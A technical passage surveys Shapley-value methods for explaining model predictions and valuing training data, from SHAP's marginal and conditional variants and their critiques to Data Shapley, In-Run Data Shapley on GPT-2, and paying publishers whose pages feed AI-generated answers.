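| Marginal | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Conditional | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Oblique projection | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Although the model uses feature 2 twice, the feature's conditional Shapley value is zero because its two contributions cancel. When it joins first, it raises the expected prediction from 0.8 to 2.6. When it joins second, it lowers the expected prediction from 6.8 to 5, because the expected value of x₂ given x₁ = 2 is higher than 1.

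The oblique shares are easier to match to the formula, but in this example they are identical to the shares from baseline replacement with zeros, which needs no projection. They also divide the full 5, whereas the marginal and conditional shares divide the 4.2 by which the prediction exceeds its average. The proposal also depends on the assumption that a good attribution should mirror the model's formula. Frye and colleagues' objection was that many formulas can describe the same behaviour on real data. A neural network also has no short formula to compare the shares with.

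### What the software computes

Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field, while Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, say that the marginal version has become dominant. Whitehouse and colleagues have better evidence about practice. They report that the most widely used open-source SHAP packages compute marginal expectations, and that Lundberg and co-authors came to favor the marginal version in 2020 because of its causal interpretation.

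An early SHAP method for tree-based models used neither the marginal nor the conditional approach. It filled in missing features according to how the training data had split among each tree's branches. Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly matched the marginal Shapley values, and Janzing and colleagues note that its developers had changed it to agree with the marginal approach by late 2019.

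A common SHAP package today will therefore most likely give shares of (1, 0) for the model f(x) = x₁, even though the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defines them as (0.6, 0.4). Conditional shares require specialised software such as *shapr*, which works in R and Python. Heskes and colleagues computed their causal shares by changing the sampling step in an earlier version of *shapr*. This method requires the user to provide the causal order.

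## Which quantity is divided, and who counts as a player

Analysts choose which number to divide and which players will share it before they fill in any missing features. In machine learning it is easy to make both choices without noticing, because the software has a default output and the dataset's columns supply a list of players.

### Probability or log-odds

A classifier that predicts loan defaults can output a probability p or its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 1 to 0.731, and log-odds of 7 to 0.999. Probability and log-odds express the same prediction, but adding 1 to the log-odds changes the probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0 or 1.

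A page of software documentation, SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, illustrates the consequence with a toy model. Its log-odds are 1 if feature A is above 0, plus 100 if feature B is above 1.5. Both features are independent and standard normal, so A passes its threshold half the time and B about 6.7% of the time. For an input with A = 0 and B = 0, which passes neither threshold, averaging over the missing features gives these worths:

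| Known features | Average log-odds | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.18 | 0.641 |
| A | 6.68 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.616 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |
| **Share of A** | −0.50 | −0.112 |
| **Share of B** | −6.68 | −0.030 |

B gets thirteen times as much as A when the total is measured in log-odds, but A gets almost four times as much as B when the total is a probability. B rarely passes its threshold, but when it does, it adds 100 to the log-odds, nearly all of which makes no difference to the probability.

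Even the sign of a feature's share can depend on whether log-odds or probabilities are divided. If a model has one feature and its log-odds are 0, 2 or 7 with equal frequency, the average is 3, so an applicant at 2 gets a share of −1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.999, with an average of 0.793, so the same applicant's share is +0.088.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares the probability and log-odds scales with a third, the yes-or-no decision, and finds that the sign of a feature's share can differ between them. The probability and log-odds shares disagree less when the output varies little, so the extreme numbers in the toy model exaggerate what most users will see. But the problem also occurs outside toy models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the order of important features in a tree-based model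 changes with the scale.

Log-odds are convenient for someone checking a logistic regression because a feature's marginal share doesn't depend on the applicant's other features, unlike on the probability scale. But an applicant who asks why the bank puts their risk at 30% is asking about a probability, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* recommends the probability scale for estimating default.

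### Variance and loss over a whole dataset

The question often concerns the model as a whole. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the most common approach is to compute shares for each prediction and then average their absolute values or their squares. These averages need not be shares of any total. In the earlier model f(x) = x₁, with two standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional shares have mean squares of 0.52 and 0.16, which sum to 0.68, while the output's variance is 1.

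An alternative is to make a dataset-wide quantity the total from the start. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, divide the variance of the output. The worth of a coalition is the variance that its features can account for:

v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

In the example, feature 1 alone accounts for all of the variance and feature 2 alone for 0.8² = 0.64, so their shares are 0.68 and 0.32. As *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) explains, such shares, which engineers call *Shapley effects*, are never negative and, as fractions of the variance, always sum to one. Older variance measures divided the variance cleanly only when the inputs were independent. But feature 2 gets about a third of the variance even though the model ignores it, because the definition uses conditional expectations.

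Variance measures how much the output moves, whether or not the movement is in the right direction. SAGE, the method introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), instead divides predictive power. The worth of a coalition is the amount by which knowing its features reduces the model's average *loss*, a measure of its error:

v(S) = average loss with no features known − average loss with S known

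If the outcome is x₁ plus random noise and the loss is the squared error, the loss shares equal the variance shares, 0.68 and 0.32. If the outcome is noise unrelated to either feature, the variance shares stay the same but the loss shares become −0.68 and −0.32, because any variation in the output makes the predictions worse. Loss shares are therefore useful for debugging, and the SAGE paper reports that the method can help find corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

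Whitehouse and colleagues describe another version, in which a coalition's worth is the performance of the best model that uses only its features. When the outcome is pure noise, no model can do better than chance, so both features get zero. A feature can therefore at the same time be harmful in the model someone has built, useless to any model, and responsible for a third of the variance.

### Features that cannot change the answer

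Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have argued that the average output of the model, the quantity usually divided, is the wrong one for explaining a classification. Their first paper on this, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that matter to a prediction and nonzero for features that don't.

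They define whether a feature matters in logical terms. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without making it insufficient, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add that the smallest changes to an input that alter its classification never involve an irrelevant feature.

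*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives the simplest counterexample. A model has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1.

Fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, and changing feature 2 alone never alters it, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 5/4 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it joins first and −1/4 if it joins second, so its share, the average of the two, is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is 1/4, and the irrelevant feature receives all the credit.

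The features are independent, so marginal and conditional expectations are equal here and choosing between them doesn't help. Létoffé and colleagues give a three-class example in which baseline replacement also assigns zero to the only relevant feature.

An irrelevant feature can get the highest score even when it makes sense to average the classifier's outputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which this happens to the only irrelevant feature in a decision tree. The tree has four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, so the average is the probability of a yes. Averaging makes little sense if the classes are arbitrary labels, which may be a problem for one of the classifiers in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), whose classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. But that paper also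 constructs examples with continuous features and outputs.

### Characteristic functions built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value and blame the characteristic function. In the 2025 paper they require a replacement to have these properties:

- **Weak value independence.** Renaming the outputs one for one leaves every share unchanged.
- **Strong value independence.** The shares also stay the same if the other outputs are merged or renumbered, as long as none of them becomes equal to the output under explanation.
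- **Compliance with relevance.** A feature's share is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.
- **Numerical neutrality.** The function works for outputs that are categories as well as for numbers.

Their first replacement changes the quantity from the output to the probability of getting the same output as before. It handles categories and ignores the numbers attached to other outputs, but it can still violate the relevance condition, because it is itself the average of a yes-or-no function. The second replacement gives a coalition a worth of 1 if its features are sufficient and 0 otherwise. For the counterexample, the three functions compare as follows:

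| Known features | Average output | Probability of same output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 5/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of feature 1** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Share of feature 2** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The sufficiency function satisfies all four conditions. So does a function that gives a coalition a worth of 1 if changing its features could change the output. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the two functions always give the same shares. A fourth function, which gives a coalition a worth of 1 when it is not sufficient, gives the same shares with opposite signs.

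They tried the same-output version on six small decision trees from their earlier work. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified software never did. They had designed these trees to expose the problem, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. In the 2026 paper they compared SHAP with the sufficiency version on standard datasets, scoring the overlap between the top five features from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0 for handwritten digits. The two methods disagreed widely on the bigger problems, but the overlap scores don't show which ranking is better.

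Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original SHAP paper. They reply, correctly, that popularity does not establish rigour, but there are better objections to logical relevance. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Frye and colleagues treat shares as measures of information, and on that view feature 2 deserves its share of one quarter, because learning that it equals 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25.

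The sufficiency function also ignores the size of an effect. In the model f = 100x + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, the output at (1, 1) is 101. Only fixing both features guarantees exactly 101, so each gets 1/2, although x changes the output 100 times as much as y does. If the analyst decides to ignore differences of up to 1, x alone is sufficient and the shares become 1 and 0. Ordinary SHAP gives 50 and 0.5. Strong value independence is a reasonable requirement when the outputs are diagnoses, but a strange one when they are prices, because the size of a price difference matters.

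A guarantee must also hold for every combination of the other features, including ones that never occur, such as a twelve-year-old driver. A feature could therefore be relevant only because of those inputs. The 2026 paper has a version that checks only a sample of inputs, which avoids this problem but makes the guarantee depend on the sample.

Even so, the critics are right that it is dangerous to read a zero share as "no effect". The null-player axiom doesn't imply that a player with a zero share adds nothing, and feature 1 got its zero because a gain and a loss cancelled. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives a similar warning without using logical relevance. In its example, the data lie on a ring and the function clearly depends on feature 1, yet feature 1's marginal share is zero at every point of the ring. The shares are zero because of how the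 function's values are chosen off the ring, where there are no data. Anyone who deleted features with small average shares would delete this one.

The critique has also influenced work outside machine learning. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how much each database entry contributes to a query's answer, cites the critique and suggests that its own measures, also derived from the Shapley value, could address the problem.

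### Splitting and merging players

Suppose two people each own a document that answers a question, and an answer is worth 1. Either document is enough, so each owner's Shapley value is 1/2. If one owner enters a second copy as a separate player, each of the three interchangeable players gets 1/3, so that owner collects 2/3. With ten copies in all, the owner would collect 10/11, even though the total would still be 1.

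Once the copies count as players, symmetry and efficiency make this unavoidable. The symmetry axiom requires equal shares for players that contribute equally, even if two of them belong to the same person.

The same game arises among model features under the conditional rule, which splits credit equally between features that always match. If a dataset records a person's age in three matching columns and the model uses only one, that column gets a third of the credit.

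Splitting can also reduce a player's share. Suppose a decision needs three of four votes, and A has two votes while B and C have one each. A casts the deciding vote unless it votes first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. If A splits into two players with one vote each, all four players are interchangeable, so A's two halves together get 1/2. Any two of these four players would gain 1/6 by merging.

Analysts also change how the players are defined when they prepare data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes replacing exact ages with age ranges in US census data. For one 22-year-old, exact age had been important to the prediction, but age's share became negligible after the change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which a random forest was trained to predict income and frozen before ages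 were sorted into bins in several ways. The feature rankings barely moved. The two results are compatible, since a large change for one person can have little effect on results across many people, but the second is evidence against treating binning as a general threat to feature rankings. Binning also changes the model's input, so a change in the shares need not come from the attribution method.

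### Grouped players and the Owen value

The simplest protection against copies is to merge them into one player before computing Shapley values. In the document example, each owner becomes a player and gets 1/2 again. Cost studies also merge participants for practical reasons. For example, Young and colleagues grouped 18 Swedish municipalities into six players.

Merging does not specify how to divide a group's share among its members. The game theorist Guillermo Owen (not the Owen of the variance game) proposed a rule for this in 1977. The *Owen value* averages marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Each group's total is the Shapley value it would get as a single player. With two copies in one group, the other owner comes either before both or after both, so each copy gets 1/4 and the other owner gets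 1/2.

For the three towns of the water bill, grouping A and B rules out the two orders in which C arrives between them. Averaging the other four rows of the earlier table gives these payments, in millions of dollars:

| Grouping | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |
| A with B | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| A with C | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| B with C | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

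If any two of the towns form a group, the third pays 0.133 million less and those two together pay that much more. This happens because some of the savings require all three towns. Without groups, these savings are split equally among the three towns, but a group counts as one party, so the town outside it gets half.

The Owen value is therefore only a partial remedy. It removes the reward for copying if someone knows which players belong together, but an owner can defeat it by registering the second copy under another name. Where no ownership records exist, as with related columns in a dataset, the analyst has to choose the groups, and that choice also changes the shares of players outside those groups.

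### Where the list of players ends

The list of players can also include indirect contributors. In one online discussion of the Shapley value, a commenter imagines a factory owner who claims a large share of the profits because nothing would run without the factory. An employee replies that the same is true of the builders, the scientists who designed the machines, the truckers who delivered the materials, and the parents whose money the owner inherited.

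The same discussion gives an example in which each of ten workers produces 1 unit of profit, but only if the owner takes part. The owner gets 5 units and each worker gets 0.5. Now add three more players, the builders, the scientists and the truckers, and suppose the factory would produce nothing without any one of them. These three get 6 of the 10 units between them. The owner's share falls to 2 units, as the employee hoped, but each worker's share also falls, to 0.2. The owner still gets as much as all the workers combined, so adding the players does not settle the wage dispute.

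In another forum example, Emma could save 30 drowning puppies by herself. She calls over Phil, who would not have noticed them, and together they save 50. Emma's Shapley value is 40 puppies and Phil's is 10. But Emma wouldn't exist without her parents. If they are counted as players, Emma and each parent get 15 and Phil gets 5. Adding grandparents, and everyone else whose actions led to her being at the pond, would shrink her share towards zero.

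Restricting the game to people who did something doesn't stop the regress, because parents and builders also did something. Restricting it to causes of the right kind requires a judgement that the formula can't supply. If Emma notices 30 puppies only because a falling rock makes a splash, the rock is as necessary as she is, and it would get credit for 15 of them if it counted as a player.

One proposal is to count only people whose decisions are still open as players, and to treat everything already done as part of the circumstances. This suits someone deciding where to help next, because their choice can't change whether their parents had children. It suits a profit-sharing agreement less well, because the builders of a factory would no longer count as players once it was built, and builders who expected this would want to be paid in advance.

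## Valuing training data by what a model learns from it

Jia, Dao and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit part of their medical records, and analysts would pay to train a model on them. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), they proposed using the Shapley value to divide the payment among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou made a similar proposal in *What is your data worth?* (2019) and named it Data Shapley.

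The players are now pieces of training data, each of which may be one patient's record or a hospital's whole database. The worth of a coalition S is the performance of a model trained only on S, such as its accuracy on test patients. A learning algorithm can train on any subset of the data, so leaving out records doesn't require substitute values, as leaving out features does.

### One training run per coalition

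Computing each v(S) requires a training run, and 1,000 patients form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders. For each order, they score an untrained model, then add the data points one at a time, training a new model after each addition. The change in score is the added point's marginal contribution. Once the score is within a small tolerance of the full dataset's score, they stop training and count the remaining contributions as zero. They then average each point's contributions across the sampled orders. For some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, the exact values can be computed without evaluating every coalition.

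Ghorbani and Zou tried this on three datasets with some wrong labels, using a different model for each. They inspected the data points in order from lowest value to highest and found the wrong labels early in all three datasets. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for logistic regression but about as badly as random inspection for the other two models.

Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 British health centres by how much each centre's records helped to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They suspect this is because the Nottingham patients who developed colon cancer were not significantly older than those who did not, although age is the strongest predictor of the disease in the general population. Nottingham's records may still have been accurate, because a negative value means that the data lowered the score on a particular test set,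 and unrepresentative data can do that as well as wrong data.

Ghorbani and Zou state that the symmetry, null-player and additivity axioms determine these values up to a constant factor. This is incorrect because the Banzhaf value also satisfies all three. Jia and colleagues also require efficiency, which a data market needs anyway to pay out exactly what the analysts paid in.

### Choices inside the performance score

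Ghorbani and Zou state that a data point's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. Distributional Shapley values, described in *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020), reduce the dependence on the other training data by averaging a point's value over many datasets drawn from the same population. Defining v also requires choosing a test set, a random seed and a score for the untrained model, which are easier to overlook.

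The measure can matter even for a single test case. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence in its prediction for one case instead of its accuracy on a whole test set. If a training record raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.9, it adds 0.3 to the confidence and nothing to the accuracy.

The seed matters because neural networks start from random parameters and train on their data in random order, so the same coalition scores differently from one run to the next. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, warn that this noise can make Shapley values unreliable. Data Banzhaf, which uses the Banzhaf value instead, gives more stable results.

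The untrained model's score can determine who gets paid. Jia and colleagues set it to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou measure it. In one of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, a breast cancer model trained on 1,000 patients' records had an accuracy of 68.7%. Suppose an untrained model would be right half the time. The patients' values would then sum to 18.7 percentage points, or to 68.7 if the starting score were set to zero. Each patient would get an equal share of the extra 50 points, 0.05 points, because each comes first in a thousandth of the orders. A patient whose record slightly harms the model, with a value of −0.02 points, would rise to +0.03 and be paid.

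Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, find that small, reasonable changes to the characteristic function v can substantially shift semivalues. Semivalues are weighted averages of marginal contributions, and they include the Shapley value, Data Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out. The paper also describes strategies that take little effort and exploit this sensitivity to move value from some data points to others. Diehl and Wilson argue that whoever builds the model should have to justify v. That seems right where money is involved, since the axioms can't settle a complaint about the choice of test set.

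### A fair share can be a poor guide to selection

People also use data values to choose training data. If they can buy or store only k data points, they take the k with the highest values. Suppose A and A′ are duplicates, and training on either or both raises a model's accuracy by 0.3. Adding B raises it by 0.1 whatever else is present. The duplicates split their 0.3 equally, so A and A′ each have a Shapley value of 0.15, and B has a value of 0.1.

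| Training data | Gain in accuracy | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A (or A′) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and A′ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A (or A′) and B | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A and A′ have the two highest Shapley values and together give 0.3, while A with B gives 0.4. Choosing two of the three at random would give 0.367 on average, so in this case choosing the two with the highest Shapley values does worse than chance.

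The shares are reasonable as payments, since the owners of A and A′ supplied the same data and get the same amount. But the 0.15 for A′ is the average of the 0.3 it adds when it arrives before A and the zero it adds when it arrives after. Someone who has already chosen A needs the second figure, because it is what A′ would add now.

Leave-one-out scores are 0 for each duplicate and 0.1 for B, so choosing by score gives the right pair. If there is room for only one point, they give the wrong choice, because they rank B above A even though B alone gives 0.1 and A alone gives 0.3. The Shapley ranking gets that choice right. No score that treats the duplicates equally can get both the pair and the single point right, because it must rank B either above both duplicates or below both.

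### When the highest values make a good training set

Some studies had found that selecting data by Shapley value clearly beats random selection, and others had found that it does no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues set out to explain why the results differed in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024).

No procedure that uses only Shapley values to judge which of two datasets would give the better model can guarantee a better balance of right answers than tossing a coin. A training set of n points has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, each with its own worth, but only n Shapley values, so many different characteristic functions produce the same Shapley values.

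In their example, three clients hold training data, and a test set draws equally on three sources. In the first scenario, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have data from the same two sources, and client 3 has data from the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. Clients 1 and 3 together reach a score of 2/3 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, while clients 1 and 2 reach 2/3 in both. The Shapley values do not show that client 3 is the better partner for client 1 in the second scenario.

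The theorem allows any characteristic function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. It therefore shows that the values alone don't provide enough information for selection, but it doesn't show that selection usually fails. Wang, Yang and colleagues also prove that selection works under two conditions.

Suppose a dataset splits cleanly into k good points and some bad ones, and replacing a bad point with a good one never makes a model worse. The k points with the highest Shapley values then form the best possible training set of size k, but this result does not cover other sizes.

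The other condition covers every size. It requires that each point has a fixed weight and that worth depends only on the total weight:

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

Under this condition, the value of a set S is an increasing function f of the sum of fixed weights, one for each point in S. An example is whether a kernel classifier, in which each training point casts a weighted vote, gets a particular test case right. The duplicates A and A′ break this condition because A′ is better than B on its own but worse than B alongside A, and no fixed weights can produce both rankings.

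Wang, Yang and colleagues flipped a varying proportion of the labels in several datasets and trained logistic regressions on them. They estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 model evaluations and compared the data selected by these values with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On the original data, the selected data did only slightly better than the average random subset, or worse, and fell far short of the best one. With many flipped labels, the selected data came close to the best random subset or beat it. They evaluated the selected data on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, which favours Data Shapley, so its poor results on clean data are more convincing than its good results on noisy data.

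Wang, Yang and colleagues also offer a way to predict which case applies. The analyst fits a function of the fixed-weight form to the evaluations already collected for the Shapley values, which requires no further training runs. Across 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped, a better fit correlated with better selection. Results varied widely when the fit was poor. They are less sure that the fit allows comparisons between datasets from different domains.

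### Keeping a separate value for each test case

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, attribute the problem to averaging over test cases. Two training points can have the same overall value whether they help with the same test cases or different ones. Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each test case, which adds almost no computation because every trained model has to be evaluated on all the cases anyway.

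By additivity, summing these values across test cases would give ordinary Data Shapley again. NASH instead sums the chosen points' values for each test case and applies a function that flattens out, such as 1 − exp(−λ × sum), so that further help with a well-covered case counts for less. It then builds the training set by repeatedly adding whichever point most raises the total across test cases.

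In the duplicate example, suppose there are ten test cases. Either duplicate, A or A′, lets the model answer the same three, and B lets it answer a fourth. Each duplicate has a value of 1/2 for each of its three cases, and B has a value of 1 for its one case. With λ = 2, NASH picks A first, because A adds 1.90 and B adds 0.86. A′ would then add 0.70 and B would still add 0.86, so NASH correctly picks B next. With λ = 1, A′ would add 0.72 and B only 0.63, so NASH would pick the duplicate. NASH makes the correct choice only if λ is above about 1.4.

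Tian and colleagues report that their results depend little on λ. NASH outperformed random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size they tried, in tasks ranging from logistic regression to fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Consistent with the earlier findings, ordinary Data Shapley did well on some of the fine-tuning datasets, which Tian and colleagues attribute to those datasets' uneven quality.

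### Values from a single training run

Training a large language model repeatedly is infeasible, so In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, computes data values during a single training run.

At each step of training a neural network, the algorithm takes a batch of data points and computes each point's *gradient*, the direction in which moving the model's parameters increases the loss on that point. It then subtracts the sum of these gradients, multiplied by a small step size η, from the parameters.

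In-Run Data Shapley treats each training step as a separate game among the points in the batch. A coalition's worth is how much the validation loss would fall if the step used only that coalition's gradients. By additivity, a point's value for the whole run is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

Because the steps are small, a simple approximation gives each share without any sampling of coalitions. If g is the point's gradient and g_val is the gradient for the validation data, the share is approximately

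η g_val · g

so a point earns credit when learning from it moves the model in a direction that also helps on the validation data. Under this approximation, a point adds the same amount to every coalition. Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley shares are then all equal, and the choice of allocation rule makes no difference. As Wang, Mittal and colleagues acknowledge, the formula matches an existing influence score, the ideal version of TracIn.

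A second-order version accounts for overlap within the batch by subtracting (η²/2) gᵀHG, where H describes the curvature of the validation loss and G is the sum of the batch's gradients. On GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the actual change in loss, and the second-order one within 4%.

A model with a single parameter w shows the effect on duplicates. Suppose w starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the loss is (w − 1)²/2 both for the validation data and for two identical training points. If the two points are in the same batch, they move w to 1 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. Either point alone would move w to 0.5 and reduce the loss by 0.375, so adding the other would reduce it by only 0.125 more. Each point's Shapley share is the average of these two reductions, (0.375 + 0.125)/2 = 0.25. The second-order formula gives exactly this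 share, while the first-order formula gives each point 0.5, for a total of twice the actual reduction in loss.

### A different game as well as a cheaper one

Suppose instead that the two identical points arrive in consecutive batches of one. The first lowers the loss by 0.375 and is credited with the full amount. The second gets only 0.094, because the model has already learned most of what it can from that example. With batches of one, each point's value is what it adds in the single order used by the training run, much as if we always charged the three towns in the water bill example in the order A, B, C.

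This breaks none of the axioms, because points in different batches are not interchangeable players in the in-run game. Retraining-based values would treat the two points equally. The two methods differ in other ways too:

| | Retraining | In-run |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a coalition | Performance of a new model trained only on it | Fall in loss if only its members took part in each step of an actual run |
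| What the values describe | Average contribution to models trained on many subsets | Contribution to one particular model |
| Random seed | The analyst fixes it or averages over several | The seed of the actual run |
| Learning algorithms | Any | Those that learn in steps |

Each step of the in-run game starts from the actual model, which has already learned from all the earlier batches. The sum of a coalition's worths over all the steps therefore doesn't measure how a model trained only on that coalition would have performed.

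Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue that people usually care about the particular model they will deploy. This is a good reason to use in-run values to find out where a model's behaviour came from. In-run values are less suitable for dividing a payment, because two patients with identical records could receive different amounts depending on how the computer shuffled the data.

The method also needs the validation data before training begins. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that this limits its use when people define the validation set only after training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate the values.

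### What in-run values found in GPT-2's training data

Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on the Pile, a large public collection of texts, after removing copyrighted material. Computing first-order values added very little to the training time, but computing second-order values roughly doubled it.

In a sample of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. A model retrained without those texts needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Using influence functions, which approximate leave-one-out scores, to choose which texts to remove helped slightly less. Many of the removed texts were visibly poor, but some may have had negative values only because their subjects differed from those in the validation data, as with the Nottingham patients.

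Wang, Mittal and colleagues also tracked the values during training, using a mathematical text as validation data. The value of general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, and eventually near zero. They suggest that the model learns the basics of language from such pages early on, and that the pages matter less as it specialises. Retraining-based values can't show this change, since they are computed only from finished models.

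In a third experiment, they had GPT-4 rewrite training texts, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for the rewritten version. After a heavy paraphrase, the original ranked 32nd on average. For a new text on a similar topic, the original ranked about 142nd, while a standard measure of word overlap ranked it near 21,000th. They take this as support for paying authors even when a model doesn't reproduce their words.

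### Adam and larger language models

The formulas above assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each update using past gradients. Wang, Mittal and colleagues use the SGD formula as a stand-in and report that it works in practice.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It first estimates retraining-based values for the same data and model under SGD and Adam, finds a correlation of only 0.06, and concludes that a data point's value depends on the algorithm. That is surely true to some extent, but estimates of this kind are noisy, and comparing two Adam runs with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The paper's figures for how well SGD-based scores match contributions under Adam also vary widely, from 0.11 to 0.84.

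Ding and colleagues' formula for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effect of single training steps, and training with it ran at about 95% of normal speed. The practical benefits are less certain. They removed the lowest-valued 10%, 20% or 30% of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a small language model to classify the sentences' sentiment. Accuracy was 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points higher, respectively, than after random removal. The test set had 872 sentences, so the smallest difference is about three sentences.

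They also repeated the search for paraphrased sources with a smaller model and about 1,000 training texts. For new texts on a similar topic, the original ranked 69th on average with the Adam formula and 233rd with the SGD formula. Even when the new text repeated part of the original word for word, the SGD formula ranked the original only 166th. In that test, Wang, Mittal and colleagues had found that the same formula ranked the original first among 320,000. Because the SGD results differ so much, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from allowing for Adam.

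Other recent work on language models changes the players or the characteristic function. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) treats whole datasets of human preferences between answers as the players, and values a coalition by the behaviour of a model aligned with its datasets. A handful of datasets has far fewer possible coalitions than millions of examples.

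*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. It places a record in the model's prompt as an example and measures how much this changes the probability of the desired response to a similar record. The method can find contradictory records with little compute, but a model may use an example in its prompt differently from how it would learn from it in training.

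A small model can also stand in for the large one. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method that transfers values from a simple classifier trained on the language model's internal representations. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), Xu, Luo and colleagues propose pricing data for language models with a logistic regression. They define v(S) as the regression's average predicted probability for positive test examples, minus half its average for negative ones, minus its average loss. Leave-one-out scores for whole data sources agreed closely with the sources' "realized utility", but Xu and colleagues note that they computed both from the same regression. Whether a large language model would rank the sources the same way remains to be tested.

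## Dividing payment among the sources of generated content

When a search engine answers in prose, its users have less reason to visit the pages the answer draws on. The marketing agency Seer Interactive estimated in September 2025 that click-through rates to ordinary search results were 62% lower when Google showed an AI Overview. Fewer visits mean less advertising income for publishers. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes paying publishers for what their pages contribute to each answer.

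The total is now the payment for a single answer, and the players are the documents, usually only a few, that the engine retrieved to write it. Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, argue that retrieval makes crediting sources much easier, because a system can attach each claim to a specific document. But in a study they cite, over 30% of the responses from leading search-enabled models named no source.

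### Two ways to score a set of documents

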